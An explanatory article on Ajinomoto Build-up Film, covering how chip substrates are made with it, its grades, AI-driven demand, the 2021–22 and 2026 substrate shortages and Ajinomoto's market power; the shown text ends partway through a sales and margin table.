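# Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF): the insulating film in chip substrates

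## What the film is and how a chip substrate is made with it

Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) is a thin insulating resin film that separates the layers of copper wiring in a chip substrate, the small multilayer board that connects a processor to a computer's circuit board. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto, best known for monosodium glutamate, makes the film through its subsidiary Ajinomoto Fine-Techno and reportedly holds over 95% of the market. Other companies, such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan, buy the film and use it to make the boards, called ABF substrates. The most advanced AI chips are mounted on these substrates. Uko (2026) writes in *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* that rapidly growing demand and ever larger accelerator packages are now causing supply and technical bottlenecks.

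A chip needs a substrate because its contacts are much closer together than those on a circuit board. A large processor has thousands of contacts on its underside, roughly a tenth of a millimetre apart. Those on a circuit board are about a millimetre apart, and ordinary board factories cannot place them much closer at a reasonable price. The substrate's wiring fans out to connect the two. The substrate also delivers power to the chip and gives the brittle silicon a stiff support.

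The chip sits at the top of the package, or in many AI accelerators, several chips and memory stacks sit there on a shared slice of silicon. Below are tiny solder bumps, then the build-up layers, each a layer of insulating film with copper wiring on it. Next comes the core, a stiff sheet usually made of glass cloth set in resin. A matching set of build-up layers lies under the core, and larger solder balls join the package to the circuit board. Microvias, which are laser-drilled holes filled with copper, connect one build-up layer to the next, while wider, mechanically drilled holes run through the core. Engineers write the layer structure as a sum. For example, the Polymer Innovation Blog, a site on polymers in electronics, illustrates a 1+4+1 substrate, which has one layer of film on each side of a core with four wiring layers. Substrates for AI chips have many more layers.

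### From liquid ink to film

Chips that needed dense wiring used to be mounted on ceramic. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Build-up material* (2022), IBM Japan announced the build-up method as a replacement in 1991. The method adds alternating layers of epoxy insulation and copper to both sides of a printed board. The insulation was at first a liquid varnish. Factories screen-printed it or ran the board under a falling curtain of it, one side at a time, and then baked it hard. The varnish followed the bumps of the copper underneath, and the uneven surface made fine wiring difficult. Ajinomoto's company history, *Sprinting a marathon*, adds that the liquid was slow to apply and dry, attracted impurities and left harmful by-products.

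By Ajinomoto's account, a CPU maker that it does not name approached the group in 1996 about an insulator in film form. Shigeo Nakamura, a young researcher with a background in circuit-board insulation, led the work. He chose "a resin requiring deep refrigeration", which was a risk because factories would have to keep the film cold until they used it. He then spent his weekends testing lamination at a machine builder's plant. The company says the team perfected the film in four months. The patent record is consistent with the 1996 date. *Inter-laminar adhesive film for multi-layer printed wiring board* (Nakamura and Yokota, 1998) claims priority from a Japanese application of 26 December 1996 and from two more in June and July 1997, so work probably continued for some time after the four months.

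Finding a buyer took longer. Ajinomoto was an outsider to the industry, but its timing was lucky because processor makers were just then moving from ceramic to plastic packages. In 1999, the year the film went on sale, a supplier introduced Nakamura to "the largest CPU maker". This was almost certainly Intel, which *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* (Wu and Mochizuki, 2021) credits with pioneering ABF substrates in the late 1990s. Ajinomoto's account suggests that a different company asked for a film in 1996, since Intel would hardly have needed an introduction three years later. On this evidence, Intel was the decisive early adopter, but it is unproven that Intel helped commission the film. Nakamura became Ajinomoto's president in February 2025, according to TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous MSG is ramping up production of key material*.

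### Is it made from seasoning waste?

Journalists often present the film as rescued waste. A headline by Lee Hong-gyu (이홍규, 2026) in the Korean outlet Newspim describes a nearly discarded seasoning by-product that now holds up AI chips. Ajinomoto has encouraged this idea without fully endorsing it. *Sprinting a marathon* says the group looked in the 1970s for uses for the "co-products" of its seasoning production, some of which seemed promising for resins and coatings. *Pioneering Amino Acid Technologies in Computers*, a nearly identical text from Ajinomoto Health & Nutrition North America, replaces "co-products" with "amino acid technologies". A third Ajinomoto account, *"AminoScience" and the Four Growth Areas*, traces the film to a project on making seasonings sustainably.

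None of the three is a claim that the film contains anything left over from fermentation, and the technical documents describe ordinary industrial chemistry. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno sent samples of its GX92 grade to the testing company SGS and identified them as "cured epoxy resin". Nakamura and Yokota give more detail in the US text of *Inter-laminar adhesive film for multi-layer printed wiring board*. Their recipe combines a liquid epoxy, which keeps the film flexible, with a second epoxy that gives heat resistance and insulation. The examples they give, such as bisphenol A and phenol novolak types, are standard industrial products. The recipe also includes a hardener, which links the resin molecules into a solid, and optionally powdered fillers such as silica.

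The hardener looks like the most plausible link to the older business. Nakamura and Yokota call for a "latent" hardener, which stays inactive at the temperature of lamination and starts to react only above it. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno also sells latent hardeners for adhesives, coatings and composites under the name Amicure, as its product page *Achieving both pot life and low-temperature curing!* describes. A company with that product line had a skill the film needed. But the film's main hardeners are synthetic resins, not amino-acid products. The Polymer Innovation Blog lists phenolic hardeners for the GX grades and cyanate esters for the GZ grades. So Ajinomoto probably carried over know-how and a foothold in resins rather than a raw material, and the supply of film does not depend on how much seasoning the company makes.

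### Building up the layers

The film comes as a layer of resin between a polyester carrier and a plastic cover. *Newer PCB Materials* (Holden, 2019) lists the resin as 15 to 100 micrometres (µm) thick, the carrier as 38 µm and the cover as 16 µm. For comparison, a sheet of office paper is about 100 µm thick.

**Vacuum lamination.** The substrate maker cleans the core and its copper, then dries the core at 130°C for half an hour, because trapped moisture would turn to vapour later. A machine cuts the film, strips off its cover, lays it on the core, presses it down under vacuum and flattens it with a hot metal plate. According to a headline in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, one firm, Eternal Precision Mechanics, has 95% of the market for ABF vacuum presses. The headline is listed alongside the article *Ajinomoto's chip film faces supply test as AI demand climbs* (Wang, 2026).

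The main choices here are film thickness and how freely the resin flows at the pressing temperature. Nakamura and Yokota set minimums for both. The film must be thicker than the copper it buries. The resin must be able to flow at least as far as the thickness of that copper, or the depth of any blind hole it has to fill. For a hole that goes through the board, half the depth is enough, presumably because resin comes in from both faces. They also want at least 10% of the resin by weight to soften below the pressing temperature, since with less the holes fill badly and pockets of trapped air, called voids, form. Voids show up in ultrasonic scans and sliced samples, or later as blisters during soldering. If the resin flows too much, it oozes out at the edges and the surface stops being flat.

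**Curing.** Holden's sequence is to peel off the carrier and bake the film at 170 to 190°C for about 30 minutes. If this first bake leaves the resin too soft, the chemical bath two steps later eats into it unevenly, and if the resin is too hard, the bath barely affects it and copper will not grip. The resin also shrinks as it sets, and it contracts more than the core as it cools. The resulting forces roughly cancel when both faces have equal layers, but if they are unbalanced, for instance because one side carries more copper, the panel bends. Engineers call this warpage and measure it by mapping the height of the surface, often while heating the board.

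**Laser drilling.** A carbon dioxide or ultraviolet laser then burns holes down to the copper pads of the layer below. Carbon dioxide lasers are faster, but ultraviolet lasers make smaller holes. *Ajinomoto Build-Up Film (ABF) ICP Applications* (2025), from the equipment maker MKS, shows 60 µm holes in the GX92 and GL102 grades and 50 µm holes in GX102. Researchers from the University of Tokyo, Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, Mitsubishi Electric and the laser company Spectronix presented holes of around 3 µm at a packaging conference in 2024.

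Too little laser energy leaves resin on the pad, and too much damages the copper or makes the hole bulge. Misalignment is harder to fix. The panel has stretched and shrunk in the oven, so the pads are no longer exactly where they were designed to be, and the drill has to be aligned using reference marks. A hole that half misses its pad makes a weak joint, and one that strays far enough can touch the neighbouring track. X-ray images show the offset, and electrical tests catch the resulting open or short circuit. Designers allow for some error by making each pad wider than its hole, but wide pads take up room for wiring. Better alignment allows narrower pads, so the wiring can be denser even if the lines are no thinner.

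**Cleaning and roughening.** Drilling leaves a smear of resin at the bottom of each hole. To remove it, the maker swells the surface with a solvent and then puts it in a strong oxidising bath, a treatment known as desmear. The bath also etches microscopic pits into the film, which later anchor the copper. If the treatment is too short, a hidden layer of resin remains between two pieces of copper in the hole. The connection may pass the first electrical test and then crack open after repeated heating and cooling. Too long a treatment makes the surface so rough that fine tracks come out ragged and fast signals lose strength. Holden counts these steps among those that determine peel strength, the force needed to pull a strip of copper off the film. Factories measure peel strength to detect poor adhesion.

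Electroplating needs a conducting surface, and the film is an insulator, so the maker first deposits a very thin copper seed layer by chemical reaction, usually after treating the surface with a palladium catalyst. A thin seed layer may leave bare patches deep in the holes, where no copper will grow afterwards, but a thicker one takes longer to etch away at the end. Ajinomoto has also sold versions of the film, GX-E4 and GX-E5, that transfer a thin copper layer during lamination. With these, the laser has to cut through the copper as well as the film.

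**Patterning.** The maker covers the seed layer with a light-sensitive film, the resist, exposes it to light through a pattern, and washes it away wherever a track or a filled hole should be. This leaves narrow walls of resist. If they are too tall for their width, or stick poorly, they lean or lift, and copper later gets underneath and joins two tracks. Resist left at the bottom of a channel causes a break in the track. The pattern also has to line up with the drilled holes, which uses up more of the same alignment allowance.

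**Plating.** Electric current deposits copper in the channels and holes. A higher current deposits it faster but less evenly, and can close the top of a hole before the bottom is full, trapping a cavity. Even a hole that fills properly may have a dimple on top. A dimple is harmless on its own, but designers like to stack microvias directly above one another, and a dimple gives the next microvia an uneven base.

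**Etching.** The maker strips the resist and briefly etches the whole surface to remove the thin seed layer between the tracks. Engineers call the whole sequence semi-additive because the tracks are grown only where they are wanted and only the seed layer has to be etched away. It allows much finer lines than the older method of etching tracks out of a thick copper sheet. The etch also removes a little copper from the tracks. If it removes half a micrometre from each side, a 25 µm track loses 4% of its width and a 5 µm track loses 20%. Stopping too early leaves traces of seed copper that cause short circuits.

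Another bake finishes hardening the resin, and then the process repeats with new film on both sides. Each pass loses some boards. If 98% came through each pass without a fault, about 82% would survive ten passes. A fault in the ninth layer wastes all the work on the first eight, and by then the inner layers are covered and can't be repaired. This is one reason a substrate with many build-up layers costs far more than its materials.

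### The grades and what their numbers mean

Ajinomoto sells the film in several grades, which differ mainly in resin and filler. The first ABF products, launched in 1999, were epoxies with phenolic hardeners. GX13 followed in 2005 and GX92 in 2011, according to the Polymer Innovation Blog, and GX-T31 came later. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno USA's *Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF)* (2021) compares four grades. Thermal expansion is in parts per million per degree. Tg, the glass transition temperature, is the point at which the hardened resin begins to soften. Dk, the dielectric constant, measures how much the insulator slows a signal. Df, the loss factor, measures how much of the signal's energy the insulator turns into heat.

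| Grade | Thermal expansion, 30–150°C (ppm/K) | Tg (°C) | Dk at 5.8 GHz | Df at 5.8 GHz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GX92 | 39 | 168 | 3.2 | 0.018 |
| GX-T31 | 23 | 172 | 3.4 | 0.014 |
| GZ41 | 20 | 198 | 3.3 | 0.0074 |
| GL | 20 | 171 | 3.3 | 0.0044 |

Thermal expansion matters most for large packages. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree and copper by about 17. When heated by 100 degrees, a loose 100 mm strip of GX92 grows by 0.39 mm, one of GL by 0.20 mm, one of copper by 0.17 mm and one of silicon by 0.03 mm. In a finished substrate these materials are bonded together, so the difference in expansion causes stress, which leads to bending or cracks. For the same curvature, the height of the bow rises with the square of the length, so a board twice as wide bows four times as much. The solder bumps are no taller on a larger board, so at the corners they may fail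 to touch their pads, and where the gap closes they can squash into their neighbours. An article in PCB007 Magazine (2025) emphasises low warpage for the very large modules used in AI.

The figures in the table make the film look somewhat better than it is, because they stop at 150°C. Lead-free soldering requires materials that withstand 260 to 280°C, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. That is well above the Tg of every grade listed, and resins of this kind expand several times faster above their Tg.

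The usual way to lower expansion is to add silica filler, which hardly expands. In the original patent, however, Nakamura and Yokota advised keeping inorganic material to 30% by weight or less, because above that level holes of 100 µm or smaller came out badly shaped, copper stuck poorly and the laser worked more slowly. The Polymer Innovation Blog infers that newer GX grades contain more filler than older ones, because their expansion is lower and their stiffness and Dk are higher. The newer film also stretches less before it breaks, which makes cracking more of a concern. Much of the progress since the 1990s has presumably been in learning to drill and plate film with more filler than the inventors recommended.

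Electrical loss matters because AI accelerators exchange data with memory, switches and each other at very high speed. For a track surrounded by film, the loss in the insulator, in decibels per metre, is

8.686 × π × f × √Dk × Df ÷ c

where f is the frequency and c the speed of light. At 5.8 GHz, a 5 cm track in GX92 loses 0.85 decibels, or about 18% of the signal's power. In GL it loses 0.21 decibels, or 5%. The loss grows in proportion to frequency. At 56 GHz, a frequency that matters for links running at 224 gigabits per second, only 15% of the power would get through 5 cm of GX92, against 63% in GL. This assumes that Dk and Df stay the same at the higher frequency, which Ajinomoto's sheet supports for GL in describing its frequency stability as good. The GZ grades achieve their lower loss with cyanate esters, which form ring-shaped molecules of low polarity as they harden. An alternating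 signal has less to pull on in such a material, and so less of its energy ends up as heat.

The copper also adds to signal loss. Fast signals travel in the outer skin of a track, about 0.9 µm deep at 5.8 GHz and 0.3 µm at 56 GHz, so pits of similar size force the current along a longer path. Ajinomoto's sheet therefore lists a smoother surface, along with low Df, as the key to lower transmission loss. But the roughening step relies on those pits to hold the copper in place. A film for AI chips has to hold copper firmly on a nearly smooth surface, so more of the adhesion has to come from chemistry.

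Fine wiring also needs the smooth surface. Its fineness is usually given as line and space, the width of a track and of the gap beside it. Ajinomoto's data sheet shows 5 µm tracks with 5 µm gaps, made by the semi-additive process, while Holden gives 25 to 30 µm for the dense circuit boards in phones. Volume production is harder than making a sample for a data sheet, because the maker has to repeat the result across a large panel, layer after layer, on a board that bends slightly each time it goes through the oven.

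## Working out how much film AI chips need and which stage is short

The film in a substrate is roughly the substrate's area times its number of film layers. Some substrates fail inspection and take their film with them, so the film used per good substrate is

area × film layers ÷ yield

where yield is the share of finished substrates that pass. Palliser's *味の素の価値の最大化* (2026) gives the sizes and layer counts of four substrates. Palliser Capital is a British investment firm that wants Ajinomoto to raise its film prices, so it has a reason to make demand look strong. The last three columns below follow from its figures.

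| Chip | Substrate (mm) | Layers | Area × layers (PC chip = 1) | Film, without the core's two layers (cm²) | The same (PC chip = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel PC processor | 42.5 × 37.5 | 10 | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 55 × 55 | 12 | 2.3 | 303 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 80 × 75 | 14 | 5.3 | 720 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 155 × 75 | 18 | 13.1 | 1,860 | 14.6 |

Palliser multiplies the area by all the layers. Its figure for Rubin Ultra, 13.3 times the PC chip's film, is slightly higher than its own dimensions give. But layer counts normally refer to copper, and the core has copper on both faces with no film underneath. A 10-layer board (4+2+4) therefore has eight layers of film. Leaving out the core's two layers reduces the film in every substrate but raises the ratios, because two layers are a fifth of the PC board and only a ninth of Rubin Ultra's. If Rubin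 Ultra's core carries four copper layers, however, its board has 14 layers of film and the ratio falls to 12.8.

Palliser puts the yield of large, many-layered substrates at about 80%. That adds 25% to the film needed per good substrate and takes Rubin Ultra from 1,860 to 2,325 cm². The ratio to the PC chip changes only if the two yields differ. If we assume that 95% of PC substrates pass, Rubin Ultra needs about 17 times as much film. The 25% is somewhat high for a factory that catches faults early, because a board scrapped after three layers has not used all sixteen. But the formula also leaves out the film between boards and around the edge of the panel. Eighteen Rubin Ultra boards, laid in rows, cover 80% of a common 510 × 515 mm panel, and smaller boards waste less film.

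Other evidence on sizes is rough. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reports that Tzyy-Jang Tseng, then Unimicron's chairman, said substrate areas for CoWoS had grown more than tenfold. CoWoS is the method the chipmaker TSMC uses to mount processors and memory on a shared slice of silicon. By Palliser's dimensions, area grows 7.3 times from the PC chip to Rubin Ultra and 3.8 times from Hopper to Rubin Ultra. The first CoWoS substrates were presumably smaller than Hopper's, so the two accounts are compatible, but they agree only in order of magnitude. Shan-Chieh Chien, Unimicron's chairman by October 2026, expects substrate sizes to reach 14 times the current scale by 2030, according to a headline in DIGITIMES. A square with 14 times the area of Blackwell's board would measure 29 cm on a side, so the forecast is better treated as a sign that substrates will keep growing than as an input to the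 formula.

Total demand also depends on how many chips of each kind companies make. One million Rubin Ultra substrates contain as much film as about 15 million PC substrates, but the PC industry is large enough for its demand to matter. Palliser estimates that AI servers accounted for 20% of film sales in the fiscal year to March 2025 and 29% in the following year. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that sales of the Ajinomoto segment that consists mainly of the film rose by 31% between those two years, to ¥100.7 billion. These figures imply that AI-related sales nearly doubled, from about ¥15 billion to ¥29 billion, and supplied more than half of the segment's growth, while other sales grew by about 16%. Film area probably grew more slowly than sales, because the grades for AI chips cost more.

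### Four stages that can run short

A chip company whose substrates are late can't tell from the delay alone what is in short supply. Ajinomoto may have too little film. The core may be held up by a shortage of T-glass, a glass cloth that expands very little when heated, which helps keep a large board flat. The Japanese firm Nittobo makes most of it. The substrate maker may have too few production lines, or it may have the building and money for new lines but not the machines.

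Idle capacity is the best evidence of which stage is short, because a stage with spare capacity is not the limit. If film is short, substrate lines stand idle while Ajinomoto's plants run at full capacity and it rations its customers. If glass cloth is short, substrate lines also stand idle, but film goes unused. If substrate making is short, its lines are full and Ajinomoto has spare capacity. A shortage of equipment looks similar at first, but new buildings stay empty and start dates slip even though customers are willing to pay.

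Lead times are harder to interpret because a delay at one stage holds up every later stage. Prices can rise for reasons unrelated to a shortage. Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* reports that copper-foil and glass-fibre companies cited energy and raw-material costs when they raised their prices.

Demand also grows at different rates at different stages. Each pair of film layers, one on either side of the board, needs another pass through lamination, drilling and plating, so a substrate factory's workload rises about as fast as film use. Glass cloth goes only into the core. Its use rises about sevenfold from the PC chip to Rubin Ultra if the core thickness stays the same, and more if a larger board needs a thicker core.

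### The shortage of 2021–22 and the glut after it

During the pandemic, people working from home bought PCs and gaming cards, and cloud companies bought servers. Fires at Unimicron's factory in Taoyuan in October 2020 and February 2021 also reduced the industry's substrate capacity. Wu and Mochizuki reported that by September 2021 Broadcom had lengthened the lead time for its main router chips from 63 to 70 weeks because it lacked substrates. Intel had warned that revenue from PC chips would fall, and it blamed shortages of substrates and other components.

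The shortage was in substrate making. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, blamed "under-investment in the industry", and AMD invested in substrate capacity reserved for its own use. Substrate makers had held back because they had lost money in earlier slumps, such as the one in the late 2000s when smartphones began to replace PCs. Analysts at Citigroup expected substrate supply to grow by 16% a year through 2024 and demand by 18 to 19%, so the gap would widen each year.

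Film sales grew faster than that. By Palliser's figures, the segment's sales rose 56%, from ¥45 billion in the year to March 2021 to ¥70 billion in the year to March 2023. Two years of 16% growth would have raised them 35%. More expensive grades, a weaker yen and stockpiling may explain part of the gap, but a company that couldn't make enough film would have struggled to sell so much more of it. Ajinomoto was under some pressure. It said in 2022 that it might invest more in film than the ¥17 billion it had planned, according to Mozée, in *Stock in a Japanese company that makes MSG is up 29%*. Still, the chipmakers in Wu and Mochizuki's account complained about finished substrates, not the film. The boards are called "ABF substrates", and often just "ABF", so a shortage of them is easy to mistake for a shortage of film.

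The forecasts of the time proved wrong. People familiar with the matter told Wu and Mochizuki that substrates would stay scarce until at least 2025, and Unimicron said it had allocated most of its capacity until then. Instead, sales in Ajinomoto's film segment fell by 13% in the year to March 2024, and its profit margin dropped from 53% to 45%. In April 2021, Ibiden's *Announcement of capital on investment plan for IC packaging substrate* had set out a ¥180 billion expansion of its Gama plant. Production was due to start in 2023, during the slump. DIGITIMES's *Unimicron targets record 2026 revenue with ABF and AI system-board push* reports that Unimicron still aimed to beat its 2022 revenue record in 2026. Taiwanese makers cut capacity after the pandemic, and a December 2025 DIGITIMES headline, listed beside Wang's article on the film, describes them as only then recovering from the cuts.

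Advance bookings are weak evidence of lasting demand. A customer who fears a shortage has an incentive to reserve more than it needs, and it can easily cancel a reservation that cost little.

### The shortage of 2026

By the end of 2024, Ibiden's president, Koji Kawashima, was hearing from worried customers. "We're already being asked about our next investment", he said in an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2024). In August 2026, Flora Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies had locked in capacity through 2028 and were pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030. Her summary refers to film capacity, but her headline refers to substrate capacity. She probably means substrates, because customers are putting their money into substrate plants.

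Ibiden's 2026 annual report supports this. According to 박 (2026), in *日 이비덴, AI 반도체 기판에 2조엔 투자 추진…공장동 4개 신설*, the report says that Ibiden agreed its main expansion with customers, who bear part of the cost and pay in advance. These commitments are stronger than reservations alone, because a customer that has paid for part of a factory loses money if it withdraws. Another glut is still possible, but the chip company would bear some of the cost instead of the substrate maker.

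The sums are large:

- **Ibiden, February 2026.** The board approved about ¥500 billion ($3.1 billion) over three fiscal years, as I-Connect007's *Ibiden Approves ¥500 Billion Electronics Investment, Expands IC Substrate Capacity* (2026) records. 박 gives the split as ¥220 billion for Gama and ¥280 billion for the Ono plant, which opened in October 2025. Volume production begins in stages from fiscal 2027.
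- **Ibiden, October 2026.** The company added ¥151 billion for AI-server and CPU substrates. Chiang (2026), in *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*, links this capacity to Intel.
- **Ibiden, November 2026.** Another ¥171.5 billion goes to Ono for GPU substrates, with production in the fiscal year that starts in April 2030, according to Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026). On the same day Ibiden signed an agreement to acquire land in the town of Ono. Kawashima said each factory building there would take about ¥500 billion, and 박 reports plans for four, to open after 2030.
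- **Unimicron.** The company raised its 2026 capital budget to NT$34 billion (about $1.1 billion), according to AI-Radar's *Unimicron increases investments for 2026*. It then bought a site in Hukou, Taiwan, for more than NT$10 billion to expand substrate production, as DIGITIMES reported in October.
- **Nan Ya PCB.** The Taiwanese maker expects its 2026 capital spending to rebound sharply, perhaps to a record, according to DIGITIMES's *Nan Ya PCB to ramp up capacity as AI chips drive demand*.

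The new lines Ibiden committed money to in November 2026 will take more than three years to start producing substrates, so its existing lines have to meet most of the demand until then. Quartr's *Ibiden (4062) Q1 2027 earnings summary* says that the company expects high plant utilisation and high selling prices to continue through the second half of its fiscal year. By the test above, full lines mean that Ibiden is getting enough film and core material. A smaller substrate maker with less influence over suppliers could be short of either.

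The evidence of a shortage is stronger for glass cloth than for ABF. Nittobo raised its glass-cloth prices by 20% in August 2025, according to Palliser. Two makers of core materials, Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, followed with increases of 30% in March and April 2026. Substrate makers were raising prices by 3 to 5% a quarter in early 2026, according to Morgan Stanley research that Palliser cites. These increases fit a shortage of cloth, but higher energy and raw material costs could explain part of them. Palliser also says that lead times have doubled, and uses this to argue that Ajinomoto could charge more for film. However, full substrate lines or late glass cloth could explain the longer lead times equally well. DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reports an increase in the film's own price, but this is no clearer a sign of a film shortage, because a near-monopolist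 can raise prices without one.

Equipment may become the next limit, because several substrate makers are expanding at once and will want the same machines. Eternal Precision Mechanics has a high share of the vacuum press market, which makes the industry vulnerable to a delay at that one firm but doesn't show that presses are in short supply. Finished buildings that still lack presses or laser drills would be much stronger evidence of a shortage. Ibiden's long schedule could reflect slow machine deliveries, but construction and customers' timetables could explain it equally well.

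### How much film Ajinomoto can make

Ajinomoto makes the film in Kawasaki and in Gunma, where a new plant began operating in 2025. TrendForce's *Japanese Firm Ajinomoto to Invest JPY 25 Billion by 2030* (2025) says that the company had spent ¥25 billion on expansion over two years and would spend at least as much again by 2030 to raise capacity by 50%. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) gives ¥25 billion for the whole period from 2023 to 2030. The larger total, at least ¥50 billion, is more credible because TechRadar reported that Ajinomoto's president, Nakamura, told Nikkei Asia the company would invest "the same amount or more" by 2030.

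Either way, Ajinomoto can increase its film capacity by half for about a twentieth of what Ibiden is spending over three years, and Ibiden is only one of several substrate makers. Substrate capacity will therefore probably run short before film does. The small outlay also means Ajinomoto has less to lose if demand is weaker than expected.

In June 2026 Nakamura said that, on the company's forecasts, present capacity would meet demand until 2030. DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026) adds a caveat about faster growth in AI demand. In early 2025 the company expected film-segment sales to grow by a little over 10% a year through 2030. At 10% a year, demand would rise by 46% in four years, and 50% more capacity would cover it. But sales rose by 31% the next year, and Palliser forecasts growth of more than 30% a year for the two years after that. If the area of film needed grew by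 30% a year, 50% more capacity would be enough for about a year and a half.

Adding shifts may reconcile these figures. According to Quartr, Ajinomoto can raise output by moving from one shift to several. A second shift could double the output of any step that now runs on one. Combined with 50% more equipment, that would triple output, slightly more than four years of 30% growth requires. This is a best case, because some machines may already run around the clock. Ajinomoto also makes only the resin varnish itself, and the contractors that do the other steps would need spare capacity too.

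After 2030 the company plans to rely on a third site, in Kani, Gifu Prefecture. TrendForce reports that it is paying about ¥1.2 billion for the land and plans to start construction in 2028 and production in 2032. Nakamura told reporters that the plant could open sooner if customers need it, according to Digital Today. Without an earlier start, film supply could fall short around 2030 and 2031, when Ibiden's newest lines will need film as they start up and the Gifu plant will still be under construction.

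## Judging how strong Ajinomoto's monopoly is: rival films, prices and sales to China

If film ran short, or if Ajinomoto stopped selling it to some countries, chip companies would want another supplier. How easily they could find one depends on what keeps rivals out. Ajinomoto's prices and its reported treatment of Chinese customers give some further evidence of how much market power it has.

### What the 95% counts

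The figure for Ajinomoto's share seems to come from the company itself. Quartr's summary of an Ajinomoto investor briefing puts it at over 95%. TrendForce cites the broadcaster TV Asahi for the same number, and Palliser cites company disclosures and brokers' research, so all three are probably repeating a single estimate.

TrendForce calls its figure a share of the ABF market. But ABF is a brand name and Ajinomoto makes all of it, so the market must also include rival films that do the same job in the substrates of CPUs, GPUs and similar chips. None of the three sources specifies whether the share is by value or by area. If rival films cost half as much per square metre, for example, a 95% share by value would be about 90% by area. Palliser also claims a share of about 100% in high-end AI data centres, which matters more for judging Ajinomoto's monopoly.

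Finished substrates are a separate market with several competing makers. A chip company can move orders from one maker to another, though slowly, but this does little to reduce its dependence on Ajinomoto because nearly all the makers use Ajinomoto's film.

### What a rival has to do to win an order

A rival film has to match ABF on several properties at once, including low expansion, low signal loss and good grip on smooth copper, and improving one often makes another worse. A capable chemical company can probably still make a good sample, but it then has to persuade other companies to spend time and money testing it.

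The substrate maker is the first to test a rival film. It has tuned its ovens, lasers, chemical baths and plating lines to Ajinomoto's film over many years, and must readjust most of these settings for a different resin. It then has to build complete boards, because some faults appear only after many layers. In 2026 the leading makers' lines are full, so every trial panel displaces one they could have sold.

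If the boards come out well, the chip designer has them assembled with real or dummy chips and tries to break them. Typical tests include about 1,000 hours (six weeks) of heat or hot, damp air, and hundreds of swings between roughly −55 and 125°C. Making the boards takes a couple of months, and assembly and analysis add more time, so one round takes perhaps half a year. One to two years is a reasonable estimate for the whole process if little goes wrong, and a newcomer should expect longer. This is consistent with Ajinomoto's own start, when about three years passed between the first request for a film and its sale.

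Approval of one product also doesn't carry over automatically to the next. Palliser says qualification is specific to each process and customer, and lists lower yields, redesign and late product launches as the risks of switching.

These risks are large compared with the possible savings. Palliser puts the film at about 10% of the cost of a substrate, so a rival film that is 20% cheaper would save the substrate maker 2%. If 80% of its boards pass inspection now, a fall to 78.4% would cancel that saving. The chip company has even less to gain. If the film is 0.1% of the price of a GPU, a 20% discount saves 0.02%, and one extra ruined GPU in 5,000 would cancel it. Even free film would save nothing if it ruined one more GPU in every thousand. These estimates value each lost GPU at its full selling price, which overstates the loss when a package is scrapped in the factory and understates it when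 one fails in a customer's data centre.

A new chip generation is the best time to switch to a rival film, because the designer has to test a new substrate anyway, but Ajinomoto is usually involved by then. According to Quartr, it develops film for each customer and works with substrate makers and chip companies from an early stage. TrendForce reports that Ajinomoto's president, Nakamura, described developing film jointly with end users for the larger AI substrates. A rival may learn what the next chip needs only after Ajinomoto has begun supplying samples for it.

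### Patents and scale

Patents are a weaker barrier than qualification. Ajinomoto first filed for a patent on the original film in 1996, and patents normally last 20 years from filing, so that protection ended around 2017. Yet the company's share is still above 95%. Later patents may well protect the recipes of newer grades, and a rival would have to work around them. However, Palliser's examples of valuable patents are in magnetic materials, fine wiring and moulding, and Ajinomoto sells magnetic and moulding materials separately from ABF.

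The small size of the market also deters newcomers, probably more than the cost of a factory does. Ajinomoto is expanding its capacity by half for a few tens of billions of yen, which a large chemical company could afford. If Ajinomoto's ¥100.7 billion of sales in the year to March 2026 were 95% of the total, the market would be about ¥106 billion, or some $670 million. A newcomer that took a tenth of it after years of trials would sell about $67 million of film a year. That revenue would have to pay for chemists and for engineers to help at customers' plants, costs that Ajinomoto spreads over far more film.

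Palliser adds that by-products of the seasoning business make the film cheaper, but the published recipes give little support for this.

### The rival films

Substrate makers rarely announce whose film is in which product, so most of the evidence on rivals is indirect.

Sekisui Chemical, a Japanese plastics and chemicals company, is the best-known alternative. Palliser lists it with Ajinomoto as a maker of film in a chart of the supply chain, but says in the same presentation that no qualified alternative exists at the high end. If both are right, customers have approved Sekisui's film only for less demanding substrates, not for the leading AI accelerators. Palliser doesn't name those substrates, and it has an interest in making the monopoly look complete, so its account could be missing a small or recent approval. Taiyo Ink, a Japanese company better known for the protective coating on circuit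 boards, also sells a build-up film, but has no publicly known approval for a leading AI accelerator.

WaferChem Technology in Taiwan sells a rival film called Taiwan Build-up Film, and Wazam New Materials in mainland China has developed one called CBF. Neither company is publicly known to have a volume order for a leading AI accelerator. Substrates with fewer layers and wider tracks, used for simpler chips, are a more realistic first market, because a fault costs less and the film doesn't have to stay flat over such a large area.

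Chinese makers have one advantage over Ajinomoto's other rivals, because their customers have a reason to accept a worse film. James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, describes Chinese makers as racing to qualify substitutes and puts China's self-sufficiency in the film below 5%. A Chinese chip company that fears losing access to Ajinomoto's film may accept more rejected boards in order to have a domestic supplier, while Nvidia has no comparable reason to do so.

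### Sales and margins

Ajinomoto doesn't publish separate accounts for the film, so the table covers its whole functional materials business. The rounded figures come from Palliser up to March 2025 and from TrendForce for the year after.

| Year to March | Sales (¥ billion) | Business profit (¥ billion) | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 36 | 14 | 37% |
| 2021 | 45 | 19 | 42% |
| 2022 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
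| 2023 | 70 | 37 | 53% |
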